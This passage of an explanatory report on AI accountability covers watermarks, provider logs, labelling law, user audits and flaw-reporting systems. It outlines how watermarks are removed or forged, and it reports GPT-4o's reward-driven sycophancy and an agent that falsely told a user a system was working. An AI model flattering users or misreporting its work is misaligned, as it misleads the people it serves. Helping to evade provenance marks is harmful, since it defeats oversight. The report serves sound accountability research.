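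A provider can also keep a log of everything its model writes and search the log for a disputed text. This requires no change to the text, and it works for predictable passages that a watermark can't mark. If the search looks for similar meaning, it can also find text that has been reworded. In *Paraphrasing Evades Detectors of AI-Generated Text, but Retrieval is an Effective Defense* (2023), Krishna and colleagues searched a log of 15 million texts. They found between 80% and 97% of the AI texts that another program had paraphrased, while wrongly matching 1% of human texts. A popular chatbot would fill a log of that size within hours, and a larger log offers more chances for a false match.

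The log would contain people's medical questions, legal letters and private drafts, and the provider would have to keep them for as long as someone might want to check a text. Searching the log can also harm people: an employer who receives an anonymous complaint could ask whether a chatbot wrote it. If the log also recorded the account, a court order or a data breach could reveal which employee had complained.

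A provider can protect privacy by storing only the model's replies and deleting them soon, but people can then learn less from the log. In the bromide case, a log of replies could have shown the doctors what ChatGPT wrote, but without the man's own messages they still might not have known whether he had asked about his diet or about cleaning.

### What a positive and a negative result mean

| Technique | If the check finds something | If the check finds nothing |
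|---|---|---|
| Watermark | The provider's model probably chose many of the words, perhaps while translating or rewriting a person's text | A person may have written the text, or it may be too short, too predictable, heavily edited or from another model |
| Signed metadata | The provider's system made or processed the file, and nobody has changed it since | The file may never have had a record, or may have lost it |
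| Provider log | The model once produced the same or a very similar text, perhaps by repeating what a user had pasted in | The text may come from elsewhere, or the provider may have deleted its copy |

With all three techniques, a positive result is much stronger evidence than a negative one, and none of them can establish that a person wrote something.

A positive result can still mislead, because a watermark depends on who chose the words, not who had the ideas. If a student writes an essay in Spanish and has Claude translate it, Claude chooses every English word, so the essay carries a full watermark. If another student has Claude suggest the whole argument but writes it up alone, the essay carries none. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warns that press officers could likewise put an AI mark on releases they drafted themselves. This is likely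 if Claude translates or heavily rewrites a release, but not if it corrects a few commas.

IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news industry, points out that someone who doesn't know which model may have written a text has to try each provider's detector. If ten detectors each had a false positive rate of 1%, an unmarked text would have almost a 10% chance of at least one false match. Text detectors therefore need false positive rates much lower than 1% if they are to be used together.

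### Removing and forging a mark

Editing weakens a watermark by more than the share of tokens replaced, because each replacement destroys the evidence at that position and also changes the green list for the tokens that follow. An editor might replace one token in five at random in the text with 80 green tokens out of 200. If each green list depends on one preceding token, about 64% of the positions still have both their original token and the one before it, and the z-score falls from 4.9 to about 3.1. If each list depends on four preceding tokens, only 33% of the positions are intact and z falls to about 1.6. However, a longer dependence makes the lists harder for an attacker to work out.

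Longer text can make up for some of the damage that paraphrasing does to a watermark. In *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2023), Kirchenbauer and colleagues had people paraphrase watermarked text. The test needed about 800 tokens on average to detect the watermark, with a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000. A paraphrased article might therefore still be recognisable, but a comment would be too short.

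Determined attackers have more effective methods than paraphrasing. In *Watermark Stealing in Large Language Models* (2024), Jovanović and colleagues queried watermarked models and used the answers to estimate which words the key made more likely. For less than $50, they could both remove and forge watermarks, with an average success rate above 80%. They attacked research versions of several schemes, so the figure does not directly apply to Claude or Gemini.

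The easiest way to forge a mark is to have the AI model apply it. Someone who wants to discredit a whistleblower's letter can ask Claude to rewrite it and circulate the new version. The watermark will be genuine, and readers may conclude that the whole letter was made up. Signed metadata has a similar weakness. A forger can't imitate the provider's signature without its private key, but could have Claude process a real photograph to give the file a genuine AI record.

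Open-weight models are a bigger gap because SynthID-Text works in the software that picks each word, and a person who runs downloaded weights on their own computer can skip that step. Gu and colleagues, in *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models* (2024), trained models to produce a watermark without this software, but the models lost it after further training on ordinary text. Marking will therefore mostly catch people who are not trying to hide their use of AI, including many students and careless publishers but few professional fraudsters.

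### Who should hold the detection key

If everyone can use a detector, a cheat can edit a text and test it again until the mark disappears. Unlimited queries can also help an attacker work out which words the key makes more likely. Publishing the key would be worse, because anyone could then write text that passes as the model's.

If only the provider can use the detector, outsiders have to trust its answers. A provider whose chatbot had given dangerous advice could deny that the chatbot wrote the text, and someone wrongly accused of using AI could not repeat the test. Anthropic has taken a middle course by offering its text detector in private preview to regulators, journalists, researchers, educational organisations and some other groups, and it plans to widen access. A school could therefore apply to use the detector on a pupil's essay, although the pupil could not.

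The provider could reasonably keep the key while an independent body tests the detector. The body could submit a mix of watermarked and human-written texts without revealing which are which. If the detector flagged none of 3,000 human texts, the rule of three would give 95% confidence that its false positive rate on such texts is below 1 in 1,000. Anyone accused because of a watermark should also be able to have the text retested. Limiting the number of queries would make it harder to use the detector to remove watermarks.

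### What European law requires

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to make their systems' output recognisable to a machine as AI-generated and to ensure that people know when they are dealing directly with an AI system. Deployers must tell people about certain kinds of AI content.

These duties began to apply on 2 August 2026. A late amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, gave providers until 2 December to mark the output of systems already on the market, while newer systems had to comply from August (Lewis Silkin, *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light*, 2026). Both dates have now passed. A breach can cost a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the Luxembourg business federation FEDIL.

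The law does not specify a technique. *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) provides the details. Signing the code is voluntary, but the European Commission accepts it as a way to demonstrate compliance, and companies that don't sign must show that their own measures are adequate. By 18 November, the European Commission (2026) counted 266 signatories. Of these, 103 had signed the part for providers, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Amazon, xAI and DeepSeek were not on the list, though the law applies to any provider that offers its system in the EU.

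Under the code, images, audio, video and documents such as PDFs need both signed metadata and a watermark. Plain text needs only the watermark because it can't carry metadata. Text shorter than 200 tokens, or about 150 words, is exempt because a watermark in it would be too unreliable. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the drafters discussed this limit with major providers. Most product reviews, social media comments and scam messages are shorter than that, though providers can still choose to mark them. Anthropic says its watermark applies to all text from supported models, so a platform with access to the detector might be able to identify an account that posts AI text by checking many of its short posts together.

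Providers that sign must offer a free tool for detecting their marks. They may restrict the text detector to verified experts while text watermarks remain less reliable than other marks. The tool must not keep submitted content, and it must offer a signed copy of the result, which someone could use to dispute an accusation. By 2 February 2027, signatories must also make it easier to check a text against several providers' detectors. They may use logging as well, but it must exclude prompts and is not enough on its own.

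The code is weakest on proof that watermarks work. It calls for low error rates without giving a number, and until recognised benchmarks exist, providers use their own to test their watermarks. They may, but need not, invite independent experts to take part. A regulator can ask for the documents and access to the tools. But without a common standard, two providers could both claim low error rates even if one wrongly flagged a hundred times as many human texts as the other.

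Deployers have to label deepfakes, which the law defines as images, audio or video that falsely appear authentic. For artistic and satirical works, a discreet notice is enough. Deployers must also label AI text that they publish to inform people about matters of public interest. The code provides an "AI" icon that they can place near the headline. The text rule does not cover a chatbot's private advice to one person, which is not published, or an AI-written novel.

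A publisher doesn't have to label a text if someone takes editorial responsibility for it and it has been through human review or editorial control. Suppose a local news site has Claude write its report of a council meeting. If an editor checks the report and the site stands behind it, readers will see no label, though the text may still carry a watermark. The code requires publishers without established editorial procedures to have a review policy and to name who is responsible, but not to document each review. A regulator could therefore confirm that the policy exists, but not whether anyone read the report.

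Other exceptions cover standard editing, such as correcting spelling and grammar, and some uses by law enforcement. The Commission approved the content of its guidelines on Article 50 in July. The guidelines apply only after formal adoption, which the Commission postponed until all the translations were ready (European Commission, 2026).

### The rules in California and China

California passed its AI Transparency Act in 2024 and later moved its effective date to 2 August 2026. The act covers images, video and audio but not text, so it doesn't apply to a student's essay or a chatbot's written advice. Providers of generative AI systems with more than a million monthly users must embed a hidden disclosure, give users the option of a visible one, and offer a free detection tool.

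China's labelling measures took effect on 1 September 2025 and cover text. They require visible labels on many kinds of AI content, as well as hidden labels in a file's metadata that identify the provider. Platforms must check for the hidden labels and warn readers about content that is, or may be, AI-generated. A user can ask for content without the visible label, but the provider must then record who received it and keep that record for at least six months. The Chinese rules therefore make it easier to trace a text to a person, while the European code tries to prevent marking from being used for surveillance.

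### Whether marking makes a model accountable

Supporters sometimes describe marking as a way to hold AI companies to account, and it can help with one step, connecting a text with a provider. It might have done so in the bromide case if the man had saved a watermarked answer.

However, a model's accurate and dangerous answers carry the same mark, and a person can write equally dangerous advice with no mark. Bontcheva and colleagues acknowledge in the code that labels are not meant to inform people about a text's trustworthiness. Readers may still use them to judge it. Uuk cites a researcher who points to evidence that people engage much less with media once they know AI made it. An accurate leaflet labelled as AI-written could therefore lose readers to an inaccurate one written by a person.

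A watermark also contains no information about the user, what they asked, or whether they edited the answer. Anthropic acknowledges that a watermark can't distinguish text that Claude wrote from text that Claude heavily edited. Someone who deliberately prompts a chatbot for false medical advice and publishes it is at least partly responsible for the resulting harm, but the watermark identifies only the company.

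A provider could give each user a separate watermark. *Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users* (2024) studies schemes for this. Such schemes would help identify a fraudster, but they would also let whoever held the keys identify a dissident or a patient. People would then have good reason to stop asking chatbots about sensitive subjects.

Recording the model's version would intrude less. The code allows providers to put the version number in a file's metadata and encourages them to add the time of creation. An investigator could then check whether an auditor had examined that version, and test it for the same failure. Plain text can't carry this metadata, so investigating most chatbot answers would still depend on what the user saved or the provider logged.

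## What users' reports reveal and what they miss

A watermark can link an answer to a provider, but only the person who asked the question knows what they wanted, whether the answer helped and what they did next. Users' reports range from pressing a thumbs-down button to testing the system themselves, and some provide much better evidence than others.

### What each kind of report contains

Suppose the council's chatbot from the earlier example wrongly tells a tenant that she doesn't qualify for help with her rent. She might respond in any of these ways.

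| What she does | What others can learn | What they still don't know |
|---|---|---|
| Presses thumbs-down | She disliked the answer | Why, and whether it was wrong |
| Complains to the council | Her circumstances and what the answer cost her | Often the exact wording |
| Posts a screenshot online | Part of the answer, and whether other tenants recognise the problem | What came before it, and whether the screenshot is genuine |
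| Donates the conversation to researchers | Every message and, if they ask, her purpose and the outcome | What happens in conversations that nobody donates |
| Audits the chatbot with other tenants | Whether it makes the same mistake in many test cases | What goes wrong in cases they didn't think to test |

A rating takes a second to give, so a provider can collect millions, but a thumbs-down doesn't show whether the answer was wrong, rude or disappointing. Complaints explain more, but outsiders rarely see them. Public posts reach other users but often lack context. For example, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)*, a post in OpenAI's forum, criticizes the model's absurd praise and includes the line "You are divine and chosen". Without the rest of the conversation, readers can't tell whether such a line was addressed to someone losing touch with reality, which would be alarming, or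 was written for someone who had asked for a scene from a fantasy novel, which would be harmless.

A donated conversation supplies the missing context. An end-user audit is a structured investigation led by the people who use a system or are affected by it. It can also show a pattern, because participants search for failures rather than only reporting the ones they happen to encounter.

### From chance discoveries to organised audits

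Users were investigating software together long before chatbots became popular. *Everyday Algorithm Auditing* (Shen, DeVos and colleagues, 2021) describes how a white researcher posted a picture of himself and a Black colleague on Twitter, and Twitter's software cropped it to show only the researcher. Other users then posted their own test images, and they built on one another's results and argued about what the pattern was. Twitter had tested the software for bias before using it but missed the problem.

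Shen and colleagues call this everyday algorithm auditing and divide it into four stages. Someone notices a problem, tells others about it, and works with them to form and test explanations. In the fourth stage, which many such audits never reach, the company fixes the fault.

Users find problems that professional testers miss, partly because they bring different knowledge. One company spent months removing racial and gender bias from a program that writes captions for images. It learned only after release that the program labelled mosques and synagogues as churches.

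Chatbots are harder for users to audit. Anyone could see how Twitter had cropped a picture, but a conversation with a chatbot is private, and the same question can get a different answer each time. When two users get different answers, the cause may be a real bias, different versions of the model, or chance.

What users find also depends on who they are. In *Toward User-Driven Algorithm Auditing*, DeVos, Dhabalia and colleagues (2022) asked 23 people to keep a 14-day diary of harmful behaviour by search engines and other systems. They sent in 160 reports, covering bias by race, disability, religion and body type, among other things. Participants' own experiences of bias strongly guided where they looked and how they interpreted what they found. Group discussions helped, because one participant could see significance in a result that had puzzled another. But nobody who described themselves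 as very conservative volunteered, and the study had half as many men as women, although the researchers invited every man who applied. User audits can therefore fill gaps in experts' knowledge, but they can also miss problems when some groups are underrepresented.

A few people also can't check thousands of outputs by hand. *End-User Audits* (Lam, Gordon and colleagues, 2022) presents a tool called IndieLabel that reduces this work. A user rates a small number of online comments for toxicity, and the tool predicts how that user would rate the others, using ratings that other people gave when the audited system was being trained. It then shows where the user and the system probably disagree and helps the user write a report.

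Seventeen people without technical training used IndieLabel to audit Perspective API, which Stanford HAI describes as a widely used content-moderation algorithm. They found problems that experts had already identified and others that had received little attention. For instance, the system missed veiled forms of hate and flagged slurs that the targeted groups have reclaimed. The method requires individual people's ratings from the system's training data, which an outsider is unlikely to get for a commercial chatbot. IndieLabel's predicted ratings can also be wrong, so users need to check the examples before relying on a pattern.

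Later tools deal with generative AI. In 2025 Deng and colleagues published WeAudit, which guides users through an audit of text-to-image programs. Users try prompts, inspect the images, consider what might be harmful and write a report, which other users discuss and verify. In a three-week study, users noticed subtle failures that might otherwise have gone unnoticed. AI practitioners said in interviews that they could act on the reports and would like to include them in their regular testing, but these statements don't commit them to fixing the problems. Images are also easier to audit than text, because a user can compare twenty pictures at a glance but has to read twenty answers about rent, and know the rules, to see which are wrong.

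In *Who Does What in AI Auditing*, Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026) adapted WeAudit's process to shopping chatbots and added AI agents that helped users by suggesting tests, pointing out possible failures and drafting the reports. With this help, 71 participants made the chatbot fail in 14.2% of their attempts on average, compared with 4.0% without it, and each explored a wider range of problems.

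But the participants often accepted the AI's judgements and drafts with little change. This is a serious drawback, because the point of asking users is that they may notice what experts and AI systems don't. If an AI detects a failure and writes the report, and the user just approves it, the report contains little of the user's own knowledge. An easy remedy would be to have users write their own assessment before they see the AI's.

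### How users exposed a fault that user ratings had helped to cause

User feedback can help cause a model's faults as well as expose them, depending on the kind of feedback a company uses. Thumbs-up ratings helped make OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o sycophantic, and public complaints then exposed the problem.

OpenAI trains its models partly through reinforcement learning. The model writes replies, each reply gets a score from several "reward signals", and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial individually, together weakened the main signal that had been limiting sycophancy.

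*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that users in OpenAI's pre-release trial liked the new version and were more likely to come back to it daily. This was weaker evidence than it seemed, because OpenAI had trained the model to earn thumbs-ups and also measured thumbs-ups in the trial, so a model that won approval through flattery would do well in both. OpenAI still gave the trial more weight than its own specialists' view that the model was too eager to validate people.

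Users began complaining as soon as the update was out, and they posted examples of ChatGPT's flattery. When one user mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT said the idea had potential. OpenAI withdrew the update within days.

The people who complained may have had different tastes from those in the trial. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe them as OpenAI's most vocal users, and nothing shows that they were a majority. They also saw the problem across many replies. A person who rates one reply may enjoy being called a genius, but may feel differently after seeing that ChatGPT calls everyone a genius. Users could see this pattern because they compared examples in public, much as they had with Twitter's cropped pictures.

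In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. It promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction and thanked the people who had spoken up. In a second account three days later, OpenAI identified the new reward signal and admitted that it had been wrong to release the model based on users' approval.

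Long-term satisfaction would be a better measure, but it would not have caught every problem. In March, weeks before the update, OpenAI's leaders received a surge of emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe. The senders were delighted with the chatbot, but their emails were among the first signs that it was feeding some people's delusions. At the time, OpenAI was not searching conversations for signs of psychological distress.

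Public complaints had limits too. Users objected loudly when the model suddenly became more sycophantic, and OpenAI restored a milder version from late March. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, that version was also sycophantic. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had acknowledged that "the last couple of" updates had this fault.

### What a satisfaction score leaves out

One problem with a rating button is that the provider doesn't learn what the user was trying to do. In *MonitrLLM*, Ojewale, Encarnación and colleagues (2026) tested a browser extension that collects this information. The user submits a link to a ChatGPT conversation, describes it, states its purpose and how it went, and rates their satisfaction from 1 to 5. In a two-week trial, 26 students submitted 206 reports. The researchers could analyse 194 of them, because the links in the other 12 no longer worked.

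Students gave their conversations an average rating of 4.19 out of 5, yet reported that 45 of the conversations, or about 23%, had failed in some way. The average was still high because the 149 conversations without a failure averaged 4.54 and the failed ones averaged 3.02. One student sent 16 follow-up messages and rated the conversation 4, but noted that the answers were inaccurate about 10% of the time.

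| What went wrong | Conversations | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT misunderstood the request | 15 | 2.80 |
| The student was dissatisfied, but the cause was unclear | 11 | 3.18 |
| Repeated attempts produced nothing usable | 10 | 2.60 |
| ChatGPT made a factual error | 7 | 3.57 |
| ChatGPT couldn't do the task, or gave inadequate sources | 2 | 4.00 |

The students rated conversations with factual errors higher than those in which ChatGPT misunderstood them or wasted their time. There were only seven factual errors, so the difference could be due to chance. But if it holds more widely, a company that trains its model on ratings will teach it to avoid annoying people more than to avoid misleading them.

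Conversations with at least one follow-up message failed 30% of the time, compared with 12% for those with a single exchange. This doesn't show that long conversations cause failures, since a student who gets a bad answer has a reason to keep asking. A provider that measures usage by counting messages could therefore mistake a student's difficulty for enthusiasm.

The 23% figure can't be taken as ChatGPT's overall failure rate, because the participants came from one university and chose which conversations to report. They may have picked unusually bad or unusually good ones. The researchers also asked them not to submit anything sensitive, which would exclude many of the conversations about health and relationships in which sycophancy matters most. The researchers counted a failure only when the student had signalled one, so errors that nobody noticed don't appear. Ojewale and colleagues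 suggest adding an option that collects a random fraction of each volunteer's conversations. Comparing these with the reported ones would show how far people's choices about what to report distort the results, although even the random sample would cover only people willing to install the extension.

### Searching public posts for new harms

Researchers can study far more people by using what users have already written online. In *Move Fast and Mend Things*, Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) used a language model to search 5.7 million Reddit posts from January 2025 to June 2026. The model picked out 575,000 posts about feared or actual harm from AI and sorted them into 12 broad categories and 47 narrower ones.

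The narrower categories are the most useful because they include harms that experts had not listed separately. One is grief over the loss of an AI companion, with about 8,500 posts. Such posts rose sharply in August 2025, when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, and again in February 2026, when it retired GPT-4o permanently. The increases were visible in the data within days. But Rowe and colleagues were looking back at events they could already identify, so the study doesn't show whether someone watching live would have recognised the signal among the other complaints.

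Among the other complaints, the most common was general frustration with a product, which applied to 45% of the posts. When two researchers checked 50 posts that the filter had accepted, only 35 were about AI harm. At that rate, more than 170,000 of the 575,000 posts in the collection are irrelevant.

The relevant posts that the filter missed are easier to overlook. The researchers also checked 50 posts that it had rejected, found one that was relevant, and reported that the filter catches 97% of relevant posts. But their sample contained equal numbers of accepted and rejected posts, while in the full collection the filter rejected up to nine posts for every one it accepted. If one in 50 of all the rejected posts was relevant, the filter missed as many as 100,000 relevant posts and caught only about 80%. This estimate rests on a single mistake, so the true figure could be much higher or lower.

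Reddit's users are younger and more educated than the public, and more often male and American. More than 70% of the posts described harm to the person writing. The Reddit categories fully covered 13 of the 24 kinds of AI risk on an expert list, partly covered 8 and left out 3, including the concentration of power, which few people would post about. Rowe and colleagues present the method as a way to find subjects for closer study, and it suits that purpose. It can't measure how common a harm is, because the number of posts depends on how many people chose to write one.

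### Why the number of reports can mislead

A chatbot with more reports against it than another has not necessarily failed more often. The number of failures is the number of reports divided by the share of failures that people report:

failures = reports / reporting rate

In this invented example, users of chatbot A report 3% of its failures and users of chatbot B report 0.5%.

| | Chatbot A | Chatbot B |
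|---|---|---|
| Reports | 300 | 100 |
| Reporting rate | 3% | 0.5% |
| Failures | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| Conversations | 10 million | 40 million |
| Failure rate | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 2,000 |

Chatbot A has three times as many reports as chatbot B, but B has twice as many failures. B also has four times as many conversations, so a conversation with B is half as likely to fail. The number of reports doesn't measure either the number of failures, which matters for estimating how many people need help, or the failure rate, which matters for choosing a chatbot.

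Outsiders usually know only the number of reports. The reporting rate can change when a provider moves the report button or a newspaper covers a similar case, so reports may double while the model stays the same. Judging models by this number also gives providers an incentive to make reporting difficult, because their products will then appear safer.

A count of known mental health cases can be far lower than an estimate from a sample. Hill and Valentino-DeVries wrote that the *New York Times* had found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of these people went to hospital and three died. OpenAI analysed a sample of conversations and estimated that 0.07% of its users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. With 800 million weekly users, that would be 560,000 people.

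The newspaper counted crises, while OpenAI counted possible signs of illness, and many of those people would have been ill without ChatGPT. Dividing one number by the other therefore doesn't give a reporting rate, and neither number shows how many people ChatGPT harmed. To estimate that, researchers would have to compare similar people who did and didn't use it.

A provider can estimate what share of failures users report by reading a random sample of conversations and checking how many of the failures it finds users had already reported. If it found 200 failures and users had reported 6 of them, the estimate would be 3%. But the 95% confidence interval would run from about 1.1% to 6.4%, so 300 reports could mean anywhere from roughly 5,000 to 27,000 failures. The provider would also have to read many private conversations to find 200 failures.

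A user's report can be useful even if it doesn't show how common a failure is. An auditor who reads one complete conversation in which a chatbot encourages a user's suicidal thoughts can start testing for that failure the same day.

### Harms that users don't notice

Even a perfect count of complaints would leave out harms that people don't know about, such as unequal treatment. Twitter's users could spot the cropping problem because the original picture showed both faces, but a woman who asks a chatbot what salary to request can't see what it would have told a man. A group of users could check for such differences by sending the same question under different names, if they repeated it often enough to rule out chance.

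Persuasion is harder to detect from user reports. If a chatbot explains a ballot proposal and dwells on its costs, a reader may come away opposed to it and feel well informed. That reader would see no reason to complain and might well press thumbs-up. Similarly, Sharma and colleagues found that users gave unusually high approval to conversations that could distort their grasp of reality. User reports can't measure this effect, but researchers could do so by randomly assigning people to use the chatbot or not and comparing their opinions afterwards.

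A confident error may also go unnoticed until it has done damage. In the study by Rowe and colleagues, an AI agent repeatedly told one Reddit user that a system was connected and working. The user discovered only by testing it that the agent had never set up part of it. Most people don't run such tests. In the MonitrLLM trial, students reported failures in 32% of conversations about programming but only 11.5% of those asking for plans or advice. ChatGPT may have been better at giving advice, or students may have noticed when code didn't run but had no similar way to find out that advice was bad.

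Some harms depend on what a chatbot has learned about a particular person. In *Identifying Harm in Personalized, Generative AI Systems Requires User-Centered Auditing*, Cha (2026) argues that most audits would miss these harms because they use accounts without any history. Cha also points out that two people from the same group may disagree about whether an answer is offensive, and that one person's view can change. Someone might at first enjoy recommendations for food from their own culture and later find them stereotyped.

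Cha offers arguments rather than measurements, but they imply that a user who reports a harmful answer may be right even if an auditor with a new account can't reproduce it. To check the report, the auditor would need the user's earlier conversations or whatever the chatbot has stored about the user, not just a screenshot of the answer.

### When many people report the same thing

A provider or regulator may have good reason to be suspicious when hundreds of similar reports arrive in one afternoon. They could come from a competitor or from a political group that wants a chatbot to stop giving a particular answer. AI makes such campaigns easier, since one person can use it to generate several hundred complaints in different styles.

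Discarding reports that seem coordinated would be a mistake, because a genuine everyday audit looks much the same. Twitter's users, for example, sent a burst of similar posts, encouraged one another and set out to prove a point. The number and speed of reports therefore don't show whether a group is honest.

It is better to check what the reports contain than to count them. If each report links to the full conversation, an investigator can confirm that the exchanges took place and repeat a random sample of the tests. These checks won't expose a user who deliberately provoked the model and left that out of the description, but the investigator can often see it in the transcript. Ten reproducible reports are stronger evidence than a thousand that nobody can reproduce, so the size of a campaign matters less.

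Even a sincere campaign may not represent other users. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, many people protested that they had lost a companion, and the company brought the model back for a time. Their distress was real, but Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that experts considered the new model safer. People who had benefited from the change had little reason to campaign for it.

### The burden of reporting

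Reporting takes time, and people who are already badly served have the most to report. The Eticas Foundation, which works on algorithmic audits, objects that end-user audits shift responsibility onto individuals who may lack the technical knowledge to build a case. Tools such as IndieLabel reduce the knowledge users need but not the work they have to do. Payment is often small. DeVos and colleagues paid $5 per diary report, up to $30, and the students who tested MonitrLLM were entered in a draw for six $50 gift cards.

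The work can also be upsetting. Park and colleagues note that auditors may have to read harmful content and sometimes invent harmful scenarios. For example, someone insulted by a chatbot because of a disability would have to provoke more insults to show that the first one wasn't an accident.

Cha sees a similar problem with chatbots that learn from each user what that user finds harmful. Users whose views the system predicts poorly would have to correct it often, while others would rarely need to, and each correction would require them to reveal more about their identity and experiences.

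Those who suffer most may be unable to report. Adam Raine, a teenager in California who had talked to ChatGPT about suicide, died by suicide in April 2025, and his parents sued OpenAI. Others may be too afraid to report. One Reddit user had told a chatbot about intrusive thoughts, as if to a therapist, and later deleted the account and all the conversations, terrified that they might leak or that the police would see them. An auditor would learn a great deal from such conversations, but this user is very unlikely to donate them.

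Researchers could let people report what happened without attaching the conversation. More people would then report problems, but investigators couldn't check their accounts against what the chatbot wrote.

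## Whether users' findings change anything

A tenant who shows that the council's chatbot gives wrong answers about rent can't make the council fix the chatbot. She may only be able to supply evidence, or she and other tenants may help decide which mistakes are serious, what rules the chatbot must follow, or whether it stays in use.

### How much power users have

| Degree of participation | What the tenants can do | What the council still decides |
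|---|---|---|
| Supplying evidence | Send in wrong answers | Whether the answers matter |
| Judging evidence | Sit on a panel that rates how serious each mistake is | Whether to fix the mistakes |
| Setting the standard | Write a rule, such as that only a person may turn a tenant away | Whether and how to apply the rule |
| Compelling a response | Use a legal right to a correction or to a review by a person | How to comply |

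Pressing thumbs-down only supplies evidence. An end-user audit lets people judge it as well, but the company can still ignore their judgement.

In *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969), an essay about federal programmes for poor city neighbourhoods, the American policy analyst Sherry Arnstein ranked forms of participation by how much power they give residents. The ladder has eight rungs. On the lowest two, manipulation and therapy, officials try to win residents over or treat them as the problem. On the next three, informing, consultation and placation, residents can hear and be heard, but officials still make the decisions. Residents gain real power only on the top three rungs, which are partnership, delegated power and citizen control. Arnstein objected that consultation let officials claim to have considered every side while only some sides benefited.

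Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020) accuse the technology industry of "participation-washing" in *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*. When cities began to require public workshops before approving building projects, some workshops came to be held for show, and the experts ignored the results. An AI company could likewise hold a workshop with disabled users, publicise it and change nothing.

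Sloane and colleagues also argue that much participation is unpaid work. People who pick out the traffic lights in a website's security check may be labelling pictures for a machine, often without knowing it. Rating a chatbot's answers is similar, since OpenAI used such ratings to train GPT-4o. Sloane and colleagues want companies to ask for consent, let people opt out and pay those who choose to contribute. The developers of WeAudit are working on a payment scheme for users without technical training, according to the Block Center for Technology and Society's *Supporting Participatory AI Auditing of Generative AI Systems*. Existing "bug bounties", which reward people for finding flaws, mostly go to security specialists.

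People with very little power still find real faults, which is the best reply to Sloane and colleagues. ChatGPT's users had no formal say over the sycophantic update, yet OpenAI withdrew it within days of their complaints. This doesn't refute Sloane and colleagues, because a consultation can find a serious fault and also help the company excuse ignoring others. A company could answer that criticism by publishing what users found and what it did about each finding.

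### From a report to a correction

Suppose a nurse notices that a chatbot recommends too much of a children's medicine whenever the question gives the child's weight in pounds. She wants the company to fix it.

A nurse who finds a dosing mistake in a chatbot's answer first has to find out where to report it. For *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 reporting systems run by AI companies, security organisations and incident databases, and consulted 49 experts. Many of the AI researchers they spoke to didn't know how to report a flaw to OpenAI or Anthropic, so the nurse probably wouldn't either. Three of the four company forms were for "vulnerabilities", a computer security term that doesn't fit a dosing mistake well. Only 3 of the 12 systems accept anonymous reports, which would matter to her if her hospital forbids staff to use chatbots.

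To reproduce the mistake, the company then needs to know which version she used, where she was, and whether she reached the model through the company's app, the API or another firm's product. Most forms have a field for the model's name but not for these details. If she used a hospital app built on Claude, Anthropic might enter her question in its own app, get a correct dose and close the report. Asking for more details would help, but long forms discourage people from reporting. The forms in the survey ranged from 7 fields to 53.

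Next, staff rank the report against others by how much harm the fault could do and how many people it could affect. The nurse has no say in the ranking. Staff who come from computer security might rank a clever attack above a dosing mistake, even if few people could carry out the attack and thousands of parents might ask about the medicine. Experts told Longpre and colleagues that it is critical to know whether the reporter has already made a flaw public or is about to. Only Google and CERT, a security centre at Carnegie Mellon University, ask reporters about this.

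The company might fix the fault by retraining the model, adding a filter or telling the model to convert pounds to kilograms. Staff should then test many related questions as well as the original one, because the correction might work for one medicine and not another. The nurse would be a good person to check the result, but someone would have to tell her about it.

A correction doesn't help parents who have already written down the wrong dose, so the company should also tell the public about the error. Nine of the 12 systems allow public disclosure, but Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers publish the reports they receive or share them with competitors.

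If the company decides that nothing is wrong, the nurse may have nobody to appeal to, though she could send the report to a public incident database or a newspaper. Computer security has a stronger remedy, a publication deadline, which most complaints about a chatbot's advice lack. CERT normally publishes a software flaw 45 days after telling the maker about it, whether or not the maker has fixed it. The maker can dispute the flaw's importance but can't keep it secret by doing nothing.

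### Shared reports and legal protection

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 paper also led by Shayne Longpre, proposed three changes. Researchers would report flaws in a standard format and follow agreed rules of conduct. Providers would accept reports about a broad range of flaws and promise legal protection to people who test in good faith. A shared system would pass each report to every company whose models might have the same flaw.

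Sharing users' findings matters because one fault can affect many models. If a nurse finds a fault in one company's chatbot, it might also affect other companies' chatbots, but at present she would have to fill in a different form for each company.

FLARE-AI is an attempt to build the shared system. The reporter first answers three questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could exploit it on purpose, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. Possessing or sending such material can be a crime, so the tool directs those reporters to the proper authorities instead of taking the evidence. Everyone else fills in at least six fields. The tool produces a report that other organisations' software can read, and the reporter chooses who receives it. It keeps no copy by default, so attackers can't steal a central list of unfixed flaws.

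OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Hugging Face, CERT and the OECD all advised on the design of FLARE-AI. Several organisations that helped have promised to connect their own systems to it. FLARE-AI was still an early demonstration when Longpre and colleagues published in June 2026, and they left it to later work to measure whether it leads to more reports or faster repairs. Agreeing to receive reports also does not commit a company to act on them.

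Someone who deliberately provokes dangerous answers may break the provider's terms and could lose their account or be sued. OpenAI and Anthropic promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow the rules of their security programmes, but this offers little protection to someone whose finding falls outside those programmes. Providers' terms that discourage benchmarking add to the risk. Longpre and colleagues call protection for good-faith researchers essential.

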